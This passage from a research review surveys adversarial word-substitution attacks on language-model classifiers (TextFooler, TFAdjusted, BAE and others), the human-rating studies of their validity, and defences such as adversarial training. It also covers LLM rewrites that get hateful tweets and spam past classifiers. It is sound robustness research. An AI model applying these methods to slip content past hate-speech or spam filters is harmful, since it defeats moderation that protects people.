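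The high success rates for hateful and toxic texts are the hardest to accept, because a classifier that no longer labels a text offensive is correct if the attack has removed the offensive part. In one published example, the original tweet rates a woman on a scale of 1 to 10 and calls her an insulting name. The new version keeps the rating but says "this person". In another, the attack removed all the swearing from an angry comment. The researchers write that such texts "appeared less aggressive".

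The same doubt affects the tests on other classifiers. Sultana and colleagues ran the successful rewrites through models not used in the attack, and all the rewritten tweets got past a separate hate-speech classifier. They take this as evidence that the attack transfers well, but we would also expect this if the tweets were no longer hateful. Asking a model to paraphrase the text before classifying it reversed only 1 to 2% of the dynamic attack's successes on tweets, which would also happen if the tweets were already harmless, since their paraphrases would be harmless too.

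Some false statements also changed meaning. A claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee became a claim that he "supported" it, which needs a separate fact-check.

Spam is a better test, because a message can change its wording completely and still serve the spammer's purpose. One message told the recipient to call a number about a customer service announcement. The rewrite mentioned changes to a monthly subscription and asked the recipient to call the same number. The sentence encoder gave this pair a similarity of only 0.29, although both messages had the same purpose. However, the rewrites often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers. A spammer would have to restore these details, and the classifier might then recognise the message as spam.

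In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) set a stricter rule for a different task, answering questions from a supplied passage. The attacker may reword only the question, and an attack succeeds if the answer is no longer faithful to the passage. A language model checks that the original and reworded questions imply each other, so a rewording that adds or omits a detail should fail this check.

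In one version of the attack, a language model proposes rewordings of a question and receives a score for each. The score rises with the number of errors a judging model finds in the answer, and falls sharply if another judge finds that the rewording changed the question's meaning. Sharma and colleagues tested ten models and report that the attacks lowered faithfulness by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini. Models again judged both the meaning and the errors, so a mistake by either judge can cause a failed attack to be counted as successful.

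They made an exception for an attack that appends up to three word fragments to a question. They treated the altered question as equivalent to the original because the fragments add no content, but said the attack is not strictly comparable to the others.

### Small edits against instructed classifiers

TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE all need the classifier's score for each label, because they rank words or edits by how much each one lowers the score. Sultana and colleagues point out that modern language models do not expose these scores. If the target returns only a label, deleting a single word usually leaves that label unchanged, so the attacker learns nothing about which words matter.

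Small edits still harm language models in several kinds of test. In Zhao and colleagues' study of typing errors, even one typo per ten words lowered the Gemma models' scores, though the larger models lost less. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mamta and Cocarascu, which found that language models are still vulnerable to word and character changes that preserve meaning.

Sultana and colleagues found that PromptAttack, a 2023 method, almost never worked on their own texts. PromptAttack asks a language model to alter a text in fixed ways, such as adding random characters, introducing typos, replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing. They switched off its limits on how many words it may change and how far the meaning may drift, but it still failed on every text in seven of the ten combinations of model and text collection. In the other three, it succeeded on about 1% of texts, roughly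 one text each.

The researchers used the version that combines several kinds of edit, so the results do not show the separate effects of typos and synonyms, but the combined rates are so low that no single kind can have done much damage. The texts were also easy to classify, because the researchers deliberately chose severely toxic comments and the most blatant falsehoods, on which the models were more accurate.

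PromptAttack also does not base its edits on what influenced the target's decision. In Jin and colleagues' test of BERT, random synonym swaps did far less damage than swaps chosen on that basis. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B might therefore do worse against an attacker who could see their scores for each label.

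## The 2020 re-examination of TextFooler

The designers of TextFooler and the genetic attack set their own rules for what counted as a harmless edit and ran their own tests with readers. In 2020, Morris and colleagues checked whether the texts these attacks produced kept their meaning, stayed grammatical and looked unmodified, as the designers had intended, and found that many did not. They then tightened TextFooler's rules until readers agreed that the edits preserved the meaning, and the attack's success rate on one-sentence film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

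### What readers had to judge

The researchers ran TextFooler against BERT classifiers on three datasets: full film reviews (IMDB), one-sentence film reviews (MR) and customer reviews (Yelp). They ran the genetic attack against a recurrent network on IMDB. They then randomly sampled 100 texts from the successful results for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each text. Workers had to have completed more than 5,000 earlier tasks with a success rate above 99%.

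Each worker saw the original and the altered text side by side, in random order, with the differing characters highlighted. The worker then rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that an attack preserves meaning if the average rating is at least 4 (agree).

TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. TextFooler scored highest on IMDB (3.41) and lowest on Yelp (3.05). The researchers suspect that it beat the genetic attack because it also uses a sentence encoder to compare whole sentences.

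The workers often disagreed. On average, the most popular of the five answers got 5.09 of the ten votes, compared with about 3.8 if all ten had answered at random. An average rating near 3 can therefore come from a split between readers who accepted a change and readers who rejected it.

Jin and colleagues had reported a much better result for TextFooler, 0.91 out of 1, from judges who rated how similar the original and altered texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this question favours synonym attacks, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Mechanical Turk's ready-made sentence-comparison form has the same weakness, since its scale runs from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Asking about the changes and highlighting them both direct the reader to the few words that differ.

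One film review said that Jagger, Stoppard and the director had delivered "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten of the review's thirteen words stayed the same, so a reader could fairly call the two versions similar, but few would say they mean the same thing. The attack counted as a success because BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. The new prediction is at least defensible, since the altered sentence sounds more like a complaint than praise.

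The two studies differed in more than the wording of their questions. Jin and colleagues used two judges per task, a three-point scale and texts that had fooled a recurrent network. Morris and colleagues did not publish ratings of the same texts under both questions, so their figures do not separate the effect of the wording from the effects of these other differences.

### Grammar and suspicion

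The researchers checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, instead of human readers. LanguageTool applies thousands of hand-written rules and flags unusual sequences of words. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

Some of these errors are ones that people rarely make. The table counts four kinds across 3,115 pairs of texts from both attacks.

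| Error | In the originals | In the altered texts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "to" | 2 | 123 | "they don't really want to knew" |
| "A" before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates, lanky flick" |
| Wrong verb form after words such as "can't" | 25 | 328 | "i can't compares friday after next" |
| "They" with a singular verb | 7 | 78 | "they does a ok operating" |

Words such as "know" and "knew" are close in meaning and are both verbs, so a check that compares only parts of speech allows the swap.

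TextFooler added errors to 61.2% of the Yelp reviews but only 28.3% of the one-sentence film reviews. Longer texts have more replaced words, and so more chances for error. The one-sentence reviews are also stored in lower case with the punctuation split off, which makes some of them hard for LanguageTool to parse, so their true error rate may be higher.

To measure suspicion, the researchers mixed original one-sentence reviews with TextFooler's versions and asked workers whether each text was "real or computer-altered". They left out the longer reviews because reading them takes too much time.

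| Text | Workers answered "real" | Workers answered "computer-altered" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 814 | 186 |
| Altered by TextFooler | 430 | 570 |

The workers correctly judged whether a review had been altered 1,384 times out of 2,000, or 69.2%, where guessing would give 50%. They flagged 57% of the altered reviews, but also 18.6% of the genuine ones. When they called a review altered, they were right 75.4% of the time.

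### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues next looked for checks strict enough that readers would accept the altered texts. They kept TextFooler's search, changed only its checks, and called the new attack TFAdjusted.

The researchers started with the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement, which TextFooler's released code sets at 0.5. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They averaged the answers for pairs with about the same cosine similarity and chose a minimum of 0.9, which reduces the largest allowed angle between word vectors from 60 degrees to about 26.

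To set the threshold for whole sentences, they then kept the word threshold at 0.9, generated altered texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, the workers agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning.

TextFooler scores sentence similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, while TFAdjusted's 0.98 minimum applies to scores from a version of BERT trained on entailment and sentence similarity. The two encoders can score the same pair of sentences differently, so the increase from TextFooler's effective minimum of 0.88 to 0.98 does not measure how much stricter the check became.

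Finally, they added LanguageTool to the attack, so that it rejects any swap that introduces an error the tool can detect. These are the results against BERT, with TextFooler's figure first and TFAdjusted's second:

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, 1 to 5 | 3.41 → 4.06 | 3.05 → 3.94 | 3.37 → 4.18 | – | – |
| Texts with added grammar errors | 52.8% → 0% | 61.2% → 0% | 28.3% → 0% | 26.7% → 0% | 20.1% → 0% |
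| Workers' accuracy in spotting altered texts | – | – | 69.2% → 58.8% | – | – |
| Attack success rate | 85.0% → 13.9% | 93.2% → 5.3% | 86.6% → 10.6% | 94.5% → 7.2% | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. If BERT starts with 86% accuracy on one-sentence reviews, as in Jin and colleagues' test, a success rate of 10.6% would reduce its accuracy to about 77%, compared with 11.5% under TextFooler.

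The ratings on Yelp improved by almost a full point but stayed just below the threshold of 4. The zeros for grammar follow from the design, because LanguageTool both filtered the swaps and counted the errors. The texts may still contain mistakes that LanguageTool misses.

The researchers printed the results of ten randomly chosen attempted attacks on one-sentence reviews. TextFooler had succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. In the example where both succeeded, a mixed review credited a film with "some clever bits". TextFooler changed this to "some clever smithereens" and TFAdjusted to "some clever traits", and both edits made BERT label the negative review positive. "Traits" is much closer in meaning to "bits" than "smithereens" is, although "bits" here means moments in the film, not features of its character.

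In another review, a documentary maker "uncovers a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". TextFooler replaced "powerful" with "pompous" and "intrigue" with "plots", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. Since "pompous" is a criticism, the attack probably succeeded by changing the opinion expressed in the review. TFAdjusted found no permitted swap that fooled BERT.

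### Which rule matters most

The researchers removed TFAdjusted's three checks one at a time and measured the attack success rate again.

| Checks in force | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| No grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| No sentence check | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| No word check | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% |

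The minimum similarity between single words accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success. Without it, the attack fooled BERT on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence check still required a similarity of 0.98. A sentence encoder's output probably changes little when a few words differ in a 200-word review, so a high threshold can still allow a bad swap.

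Removing the grammar check raised the attack's success rate by no more than two percentage points. With both similarity limits in place, LanguageTool flagged few of the remaining swaps that fooled BERT.

### Separating the search from the rules

TextFooler's reported lead over the genetic attack could have come from a better search or from looser rules. Morris and colleagues could test the two explanations separately because they built their experiments in the *TextAttack* library, written largely by the same group at the University of Virginia. The library splits every attack into four parts:

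- a **goal function**, which decides whether the model's output counts as a success, for example any wrong label;
- **constraints**, the tests that an altered text must pass;
- a **transformation**, which proposes edits, such as swaps with nearby counter-fitted vectors;
- a **search method**, which chooses the edits to try and their order.

TFAdjusted differs from TextFooler only in its constraints. A researcher who wants to turn TextFooler against a translator needs only a new goal function.

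Before this, the designers of each attack usually kept their code separately and tested it on their own samples and classifiers. Comparing a new attack with an old one often meant rebuilding the old one from a paper that left out small details. The released code could also differ from the paper, as it did for TextFooler's word threshold, according to a comment in TextAttack's code.

A careful reimplementation of an attack does not always reproduce the original figures. TextAttack's version of BAE fooled a BERT classifier on 61.5% of one-sentence reviews, compared with 48.3% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's paper. That 13.2-point gap is larger than BERT-Attack's reported lead over TextFooler on IMDB, which was less than three points. Shared code lets researchers compare attacks on the same classifier with the same settings, though it does not settle which figure is right. TextAttack began with 16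 attacks, and its documentation now lists 24.

Morris and colleagues used the library to run both searches under both sets of rules, on 1,000 one-sentence reviews:

| Rules | Search | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27.1 |
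| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's search under both sets of rules, so TextFooler's earlier lead came from its more lenient rules. But the genetic search needed 42 times as many queries under TextFooler's rules and 164 times as many under TFAdjusted's. Changing the rules changed the success rate by more than 80 points, compared with 1.4 to 3.9 points for changing the search.

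A wider comparison confirmed that the rules matter more than the search method. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran several searches, including beam search with a beam of eight texts and particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of texts towards the best ones found so far. They ran these with three sources of synonyms: the counter-fitted vectors, the WordNet dictionary, and HowNet, a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning. The table gives success rates against BERT on one-sentence reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets.

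| Search | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6% (12) | 53.4% (24) | 48.8% (49) |
| Words in TextFooler's order | 17.0% (29) | 54.0% (40) | 53.6% (59) |
| Beam search | 21.8% (175) | 65.8% (303) | 81.2% (632) |
| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 65.6% (1,063) | 80.0% (1,670) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 65.4% (2,078) | 82.4% (2,039) |

The genetic search used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations of classifier, text collection and synonym source, and succeeded more often in only one. TextFooler's method of ranking words first is still useful for long texts, because its number of queries grows in proportion to the length, while beam search's grows with the square of the length. On Yelp reviews with the counter-fitted vectors, TextFooler's ranking succeeded on 33.7% of texts with 189 queries, and beam search on 42.7%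 with 5,546.

Yoo and colleagues found that ranking the words made little difference with the counter-fitted vectors, whereas in Jin and colleagues' test random swaps did far less damage than ranked ones. Jin and colleagues had limited the random version to the same share of changed words as the ranked version, while Yoo and colleagues let it continue until the label changed or no words were left.

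### How much the low success rate proves

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" when every edit must preserve meaning and grammar. The genetic search results support this conclusion under their constraints. With more than 4,000 queries to BERT per review, the genetic search found only slightly more failures than TextFooler's search did with 27, so TextFooler's search probably missed few of them.

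The small number of queries also shows that TFAdjusted had few substitutions to choose from. Ranking the words of an average 20-word review takes about 20 queries, so the attack probably tried only a handful of altered versions. A classifier that passes this test has resisted a few one-for-one swaps from a single list of neighbours. The test included no inserted words, merged words or rewritten sentences, and the researchers say that the effect of careful paraphrases on BERT remains to be seen.

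The attack's success also depends on the source of synonyms. Substitutions from WordNet fooled BERT on about 54 to 66% of one-sentence reviews, and those from HowNet on up to 82%, even with a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.9. However, the sentence scores came from different programs, and Yoo and colleagues set no minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from either database. They assumed that words from a curated source are close in meaning and judged the results' quality only with automatic measures. The high rates could mean that BERT is vulnerable to valid synonyms that TFAdjusted never tried, or that many of the substitutions changed the meaning.

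The researchers chose the thresholds from average ratings, so some accepted texts still change the meaning, as "traits" does. Later researchers objected that the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also reject valid swaps.

### The dispute over adversarial training

Jin and colleagues had reported that adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under attack by about seven points on one-sentence reviews, while Alzantot and colleagues had found no benefit.

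Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with more runs. They attacked all 9,595 training reviews with both methods. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each set to a separate copy of the training data, then trained BERT five times, from different random starting points, on each copy and on the original data. Neither set changed robustness significantly. TextFooler's texts slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Because TextFooler produced about nine times as many texts, this difference could come from the number of texts as well as their quality.

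The results varied considerably between random starts and between successive passes through the training data. The researchers suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained a single model on each version of the data and happened to see an improvement. This is conjecture, but with that much variation, a seven-point gain from one run would be weak evidence.

All three experiments generated the altered texts once and then trained on them. A model can learn those particular texts and still be fooled by new ones, as Alzantot and colleagues' classifier was.

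The training procedure in *TextAttack* replaces the training data with altered versions and regenerates them as the model changes. On 3,000 short film reviews, this raised a recurrent network's accuracy under TextFooler from 2.23% to 29.63%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 77.30% to 61.85%.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, avoided this loss. They generated new altered texts before each pass through the data, equal in number to 20% of the training set, and kept the original texts. They also applied strict rules of the kind that Morris and colleagues recommend. To save time, their attack ranks words by gradient and uses a smaller sentence encoder, which made it almost three times as fast as TextFooler. These are the attack success rates against BERT, averaged over three runs:

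| Attack | Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Ordinary | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| Their own | Adversarial | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| TextFooler | Ordinary | 85.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% | 97.5% |
| TextFooler | Adversarial | 66.0% | 90.6% | 57.9% | 92.2% |

Adversarial training changed accuracy on unaltered text by about half a point at most. It clearly protected the models against the strict attack used in training. It also helped against the original TextFooler on IMDB, but hardly at all on one-sentence reviews and not on Yelp, where the attack's success rate rose by two points.

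The disagreement therefore depends partly on which attack researchers test with. There is no reason to expect a classifier trained on close synonyms to ignore a change from "powerful" to "pompous", and it should not learn to, because the words differ in meaning.

Yoo and Qi also tried a version in which BERT proposed the replacement words. It lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text in all four collections, including a drop of 2.4 points on SNLI. They attribute the loss to proposed words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, which leaves the training data with wrong labels.

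## Later studies with human readers

Morris and colleagues had readers judge texts from two attacks, and each reader saw all the changes in a text at once. Later researchers had readers rate single swaps, asked people to write attacks, and compared up to nine attacks in one survey. Some of these studies found that readers almost always chose the original label for an altered text, while others found that almost no altered texts kept their meaning.

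### Ratings of single swaps

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, by Hauser, Meng and colleagues, tests TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT classifiers for news stories and short Yelp reviews. The researchers took 100 swaps from each attack and showed Mechanical Turk workers only the original word and its replacement. They showed another 100 swaps inside an 11-word piece of the text, with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated claims such as "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

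In a first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The researchers then added a note explaining that two words can fit the same sentence and still differ in meaning. They also mixed in test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who got them wrong.

| Attack | Words alone: average rating | Words alone: rated above 5 | In context: average rating | In context: rated above 5 |
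|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 4 is neutral and 5 means "somewhat agree", so for every attack the average worker disagreed that the swaps preserve meaning. BERT-Attack and BAE, which take their replacement words from a masked language model, got the lowest ratings, even though the version of BAE tested requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936. Workers rated PWWS's swaps about as highly as TextFooler's when they saw only the swapped words, but lower when they also saw the surrounding words.

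### From single swaps to whole attacks

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. They estimated the share of valid attacks with the formula

P(valid attack) = Σ p(i) × vⁱ

The estimated share of valid attacks is the sum of p(i) × vⁱ over all values of i, where v is the share of single swaps that readers accept and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words. If v is 24%, an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. With two swaps the chance is 0.24 × 0.24, or 5.8%, and with three it is 1.4%. Suppose that 20% of attacks change one word, 30% change two and 50% change three. The formula then gives 0.2 × 24% + 0.3 × 5.8% + 0.5 × 1.4%, or about 7%.

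Real attacks often change more words than that, so the estimates are lower. If a swap needs an average rating above 5 to count as valid, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, less than 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. The claim that 96 to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning is based on these estimates.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. The researchers acknowledge that they are not, but argue that the estimate is generous. Three of the four attacks choose their last swap to stay as close as possible to the original sentence, so that swap tends to be milder than the others. Readers are also less likely to accept several changes in a sentence than one.

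The assumption can also make the estimate too low, because some texts are full of words with close synonyms and others have hardly any. In the extreme case, readers would accept every swap in 24% of the texts and none in the rest. They would still accept 24% of single swaps, but 24% of the attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%. The true share for TextFooler could therefore be well above 4%, and only ratings of whole texts could determine it. Even in the extreme case, about three quarters of the attacks would be invalid.

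### Whether the swapped words are synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause of these poor ratings in the word lists. Their example is a film review that says "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend", and "urge" and "advocate" for another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. An attack that merges the synonyms for the two senses can turn the review into "I highly urge it".

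They examined 4,140 news stories that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. A program worked out which sense each original word had in its sentence, and they sorted the 26,600 swaps into three groups:

- **Matched sense:** a WordNet synonym for the sense that the word has in the sentence (20.2%).
- **Mismatched sense:** a WordNet synonym for another sense of the word (75.4%).
- **Morphological:** another form of the same word, such as "recommends" or "recommendation" for "recommend" (3.8%).

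Chiang and Lee conclude that only about a fifth of PWWS's swaps are real synonym substitutions. No reader checked how the swaps were sorted, and the program that picked the word senses can make mistakes. WordNet separates some senses very finely, so a few mismatched synonyms may still fit. But the result is consistent with the ratings by Hauser and colleagues, whose workers accepted 13% of PWWS's swaps in context.

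Attacks that do not use WordNet start from even less promising lists of candidate substitutes. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had changed in news stories and collected 30 candidates for each word in three ways. The table shows how many of the 30, on average, fell into each group.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Matched sense | Mismatched sense | Other forms of the word | Antonyms | Anything else |
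|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

They describe the words in the last column as mostly unrelated to the original, but did not ask readers to judge them. Some of these words must be acceptable, because workers approved 24% of TextFooler's finished swaps, but only about 4% of the candidates from the counter-fitted vectors are WordNet synonyms of any sense. An attack's checks also remove many of the worst candidates before it makes a swap, so the quality of the finished text depends heavily on those checks.

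### What the automatic checks miss

Chiang and Lee then tested three common checks. One requires a minimum similarity between two word vectors, and they measured how well such a threshold separates matched synonyms from each kind of bad replacement. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Kind of replacement to filter out | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
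| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms for another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Word vectors therefore catch antonyms and unrelated words but miss most words that are synonyms only in the wrong sense, because each word has one vector for all its senses. The score of 0.433 means that other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its true synonyms are. A stricter threshold removes more real synonyms but still allows "recommends" to replace "recommend".

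The Universal Sentence Encoder did no better. The researchers replaced between one and ten words in each story. Even when the replacements were random common words, the encoder's similarity score between the new story and the original stayed above about 0.80. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Attackers often set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or less, so a text can pass even when a few of its words have been replaced with antonyms.

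To test the grammar checker LanguageTool, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news stories in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per story into a wrong form. LanguageTool detected 0.97 errors per story, or about one in five. TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler, relies on LanguageTool. They found that TFAdjusted's swaps are often ungrammatical verb forms that pass its strict similarity thresholds and that LanguageTool misses. TFAdjusted's recorded rate of 0% for added grammatical errors is therefore too low.

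Hauser and colleagues, by contrast, object that TFAdjusted's thresholds are too strict. Morris and colleagues chose the minimums, 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, from average ratings. In the ratings Hauser's team collected, the share of acceptable swaps rose steadily with both scores, and workers accepted some swaps well below those minimums. Thresholds that high reject some acceptable swaps, so a low success rate under them may understate how often a careful attacker could succeed.

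They tried more moderate rules instead. They also closed the gap that lets TextFooler drift, by comparing each new version with the original text rather than with the previous version. These are the success rates against BERT:

| TextFooler's rules | News stories | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| As published in TextAttack | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| No sentence check | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Words 0.5, sentences 0.88, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
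| Words 0.7, sentences 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Words 0.8, sentences 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The sentence check as published hardly limits the attack. Comparing the altered text with the original, at the same threshold, cuts the success rate by 60 percentage points on news and 41 on reviews. Under that rule, BERT still misclassifies a quarter of the news stories and half of the Yelp reviews, but the minimum word similarity of 0.5 allows many substitutions that readers reject.

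### A defence that expects bad synonyms

The attacks also tend to use words that are rare in BERT's training texts. Hauser and colleagues found that, in news stories, the median word that TextFooler replaced occurs 736 times in those texts, and the median replacement 18 times. The original words were usually most typical of the correct category and the replacements of another one, so a classifier that merely counted words would make the same errors.

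They reasoned that training on similar replacements should prevent many attacks. For each batch of training texts, their method uses the gradient to find the words that matter most, swaps up to 40% of the words for neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and adds the altered batch to the original one. It chooses distant neighbours more often because the attacks do too.

In their second step, after training, the program makes eight versions of each text, each with 40% of the words randomly swapped for neighbours, and adds up the classifier's scores. This resembles the voting in SAFER, but it uses far fewer versions and gives no proof of robustness.

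| Defence | News: unaltered accuracy | News: TextFooler's success | Yelp: unaltered accuracy | Yelp: TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57% | 84.99% | 97.31% | 90.47% |
| Training on random swaps | 94.82% | 52.37% | 97.10% | 29.79% |
| Training and random versions | 93.84% | 3.93% | 96.59% | 4.37% |

With the full defence, every attack tested had a success rate below 5%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. The result is less impressive because the attacker never faced the second step. TextFooler first fooled the trained classifier, and the researchers then checked how many of its texts still fooled the classifier with random versions added. They acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system. They expect the attack to remain hard because random swaps make it difficult to find the words that matter, but they did not test this.

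The other attacks were also weaker than their published versions. The researchers added a minimum word similarity of 0.5 to PWWS and BERT-Attack, which by itself cut PWWS's success rate on news from 65% to 16% and BERT-Attack's from 79% to 21%. BAE's success rate fell to 0.3%, so they did not test the defence against it.

### When people write the attacks

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can produce valid attacks even if programs rarely do. The researchers asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers to alter film reviews so that a classifier would get the sentiment wrong. The workers could replace single words but not add or remove any, and had to preserve meaning and grammar. A web page showed them which words mattered most to the classifier and how each change affected its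 confidence. They had to make at least 15 rounds of changes before moving on. The classifier was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with 93.8% accuracy.

The researchers ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews, including SememePSO, which combines particle swarm search with replacements based on units of meaning. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of each text from 1 to 5.

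| Attack | Success rate | Fooling texts that kept their sentiment | Average shift in sentiment rating | Loss of naturalness | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 1.15 | 0.50 | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 0.33 | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.67 | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 0.47 | 0.17 | 140,956 |

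The last two columns count only texts that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment. Readers rated the genetic attack's texts as slightly more natural than the originals, so its loss is negative.

People fooled the classifier on about half of the reviews. They had fooled it on 86% in a warm-up task without the rules about meaning and grammar. Even with the rules, 42% of their successful texts no longer had the original sentiment, so the classifier's new answer was arguably right for those texts. Multiplying the first two columns gives a success rate of about 28% with the sentiment intact, compared with 92% for TextFooler. Both figures are approximate because the researchers left out texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly neutral.

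The workers probably failed to preserve the sentiment so often because they could watch the classifier's confidence fall, and the easiest way to make a classifier less sure that a review is negative is to make the review less negative. A program that picks substitutes from a list of neighbouring words can also change the sentiment, but it isn't designed to.

Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between the successful adversarial texts that people produced and those that any of the programs produced. Among the programs, TextFooler produced texts that lost significantly more naturalness than those from the genetic attack or SememePSO.

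The paper emphasizes that people needed far fewer queries than the programs, 10.9 against 515. But the count for people leaves out the queries the web page made to find the important words, about one per word, whereas TextFooler's total includes that step. People still needed fewer queries, but the difference is smaller than reported.

### A survey of 378 readers

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy compared nine attacks from the TextAttack library under the same conditions. They recruited 378 people, about half through a paid survey site and the rest through social media and university networks, to read film and service reviews of at most 50 words. The attacks had altered some of the reviews so that a smaller version of BERT misclassified them.

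Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews in random order, never both versions of the same one. For each review they chose a sentiment and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They later saw four other altered reviews beside their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved as 1 (no), 2 (somehow), 3 (almost) or 4 (yes).

| Attack | Correct sentiment | Taken for computer-altered | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 |
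|---|---|---|---|
| IGA (an improved genetic attack) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov (a 2018 attack that swaps words one by one) | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA (a faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO (particle swarm) | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
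| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All altered reviews | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Original reviews | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that readers misclassified 28.14% of the altered reviews. But readers also misclassified 11.22% of the original reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate on altered reviews. For the four attacks at the top of the table, the difference from the originals is not statistically significant. With about 210 answers per attack, the order of those four could easily be due to chance.

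Readers did little better than guessing when they judged whether texts altered by BAE and CLARE were positive or negative. These texts were also among the less suspicious, so an attack that uses a language model to propose words can produce natural sentences that express the wrong opinion.

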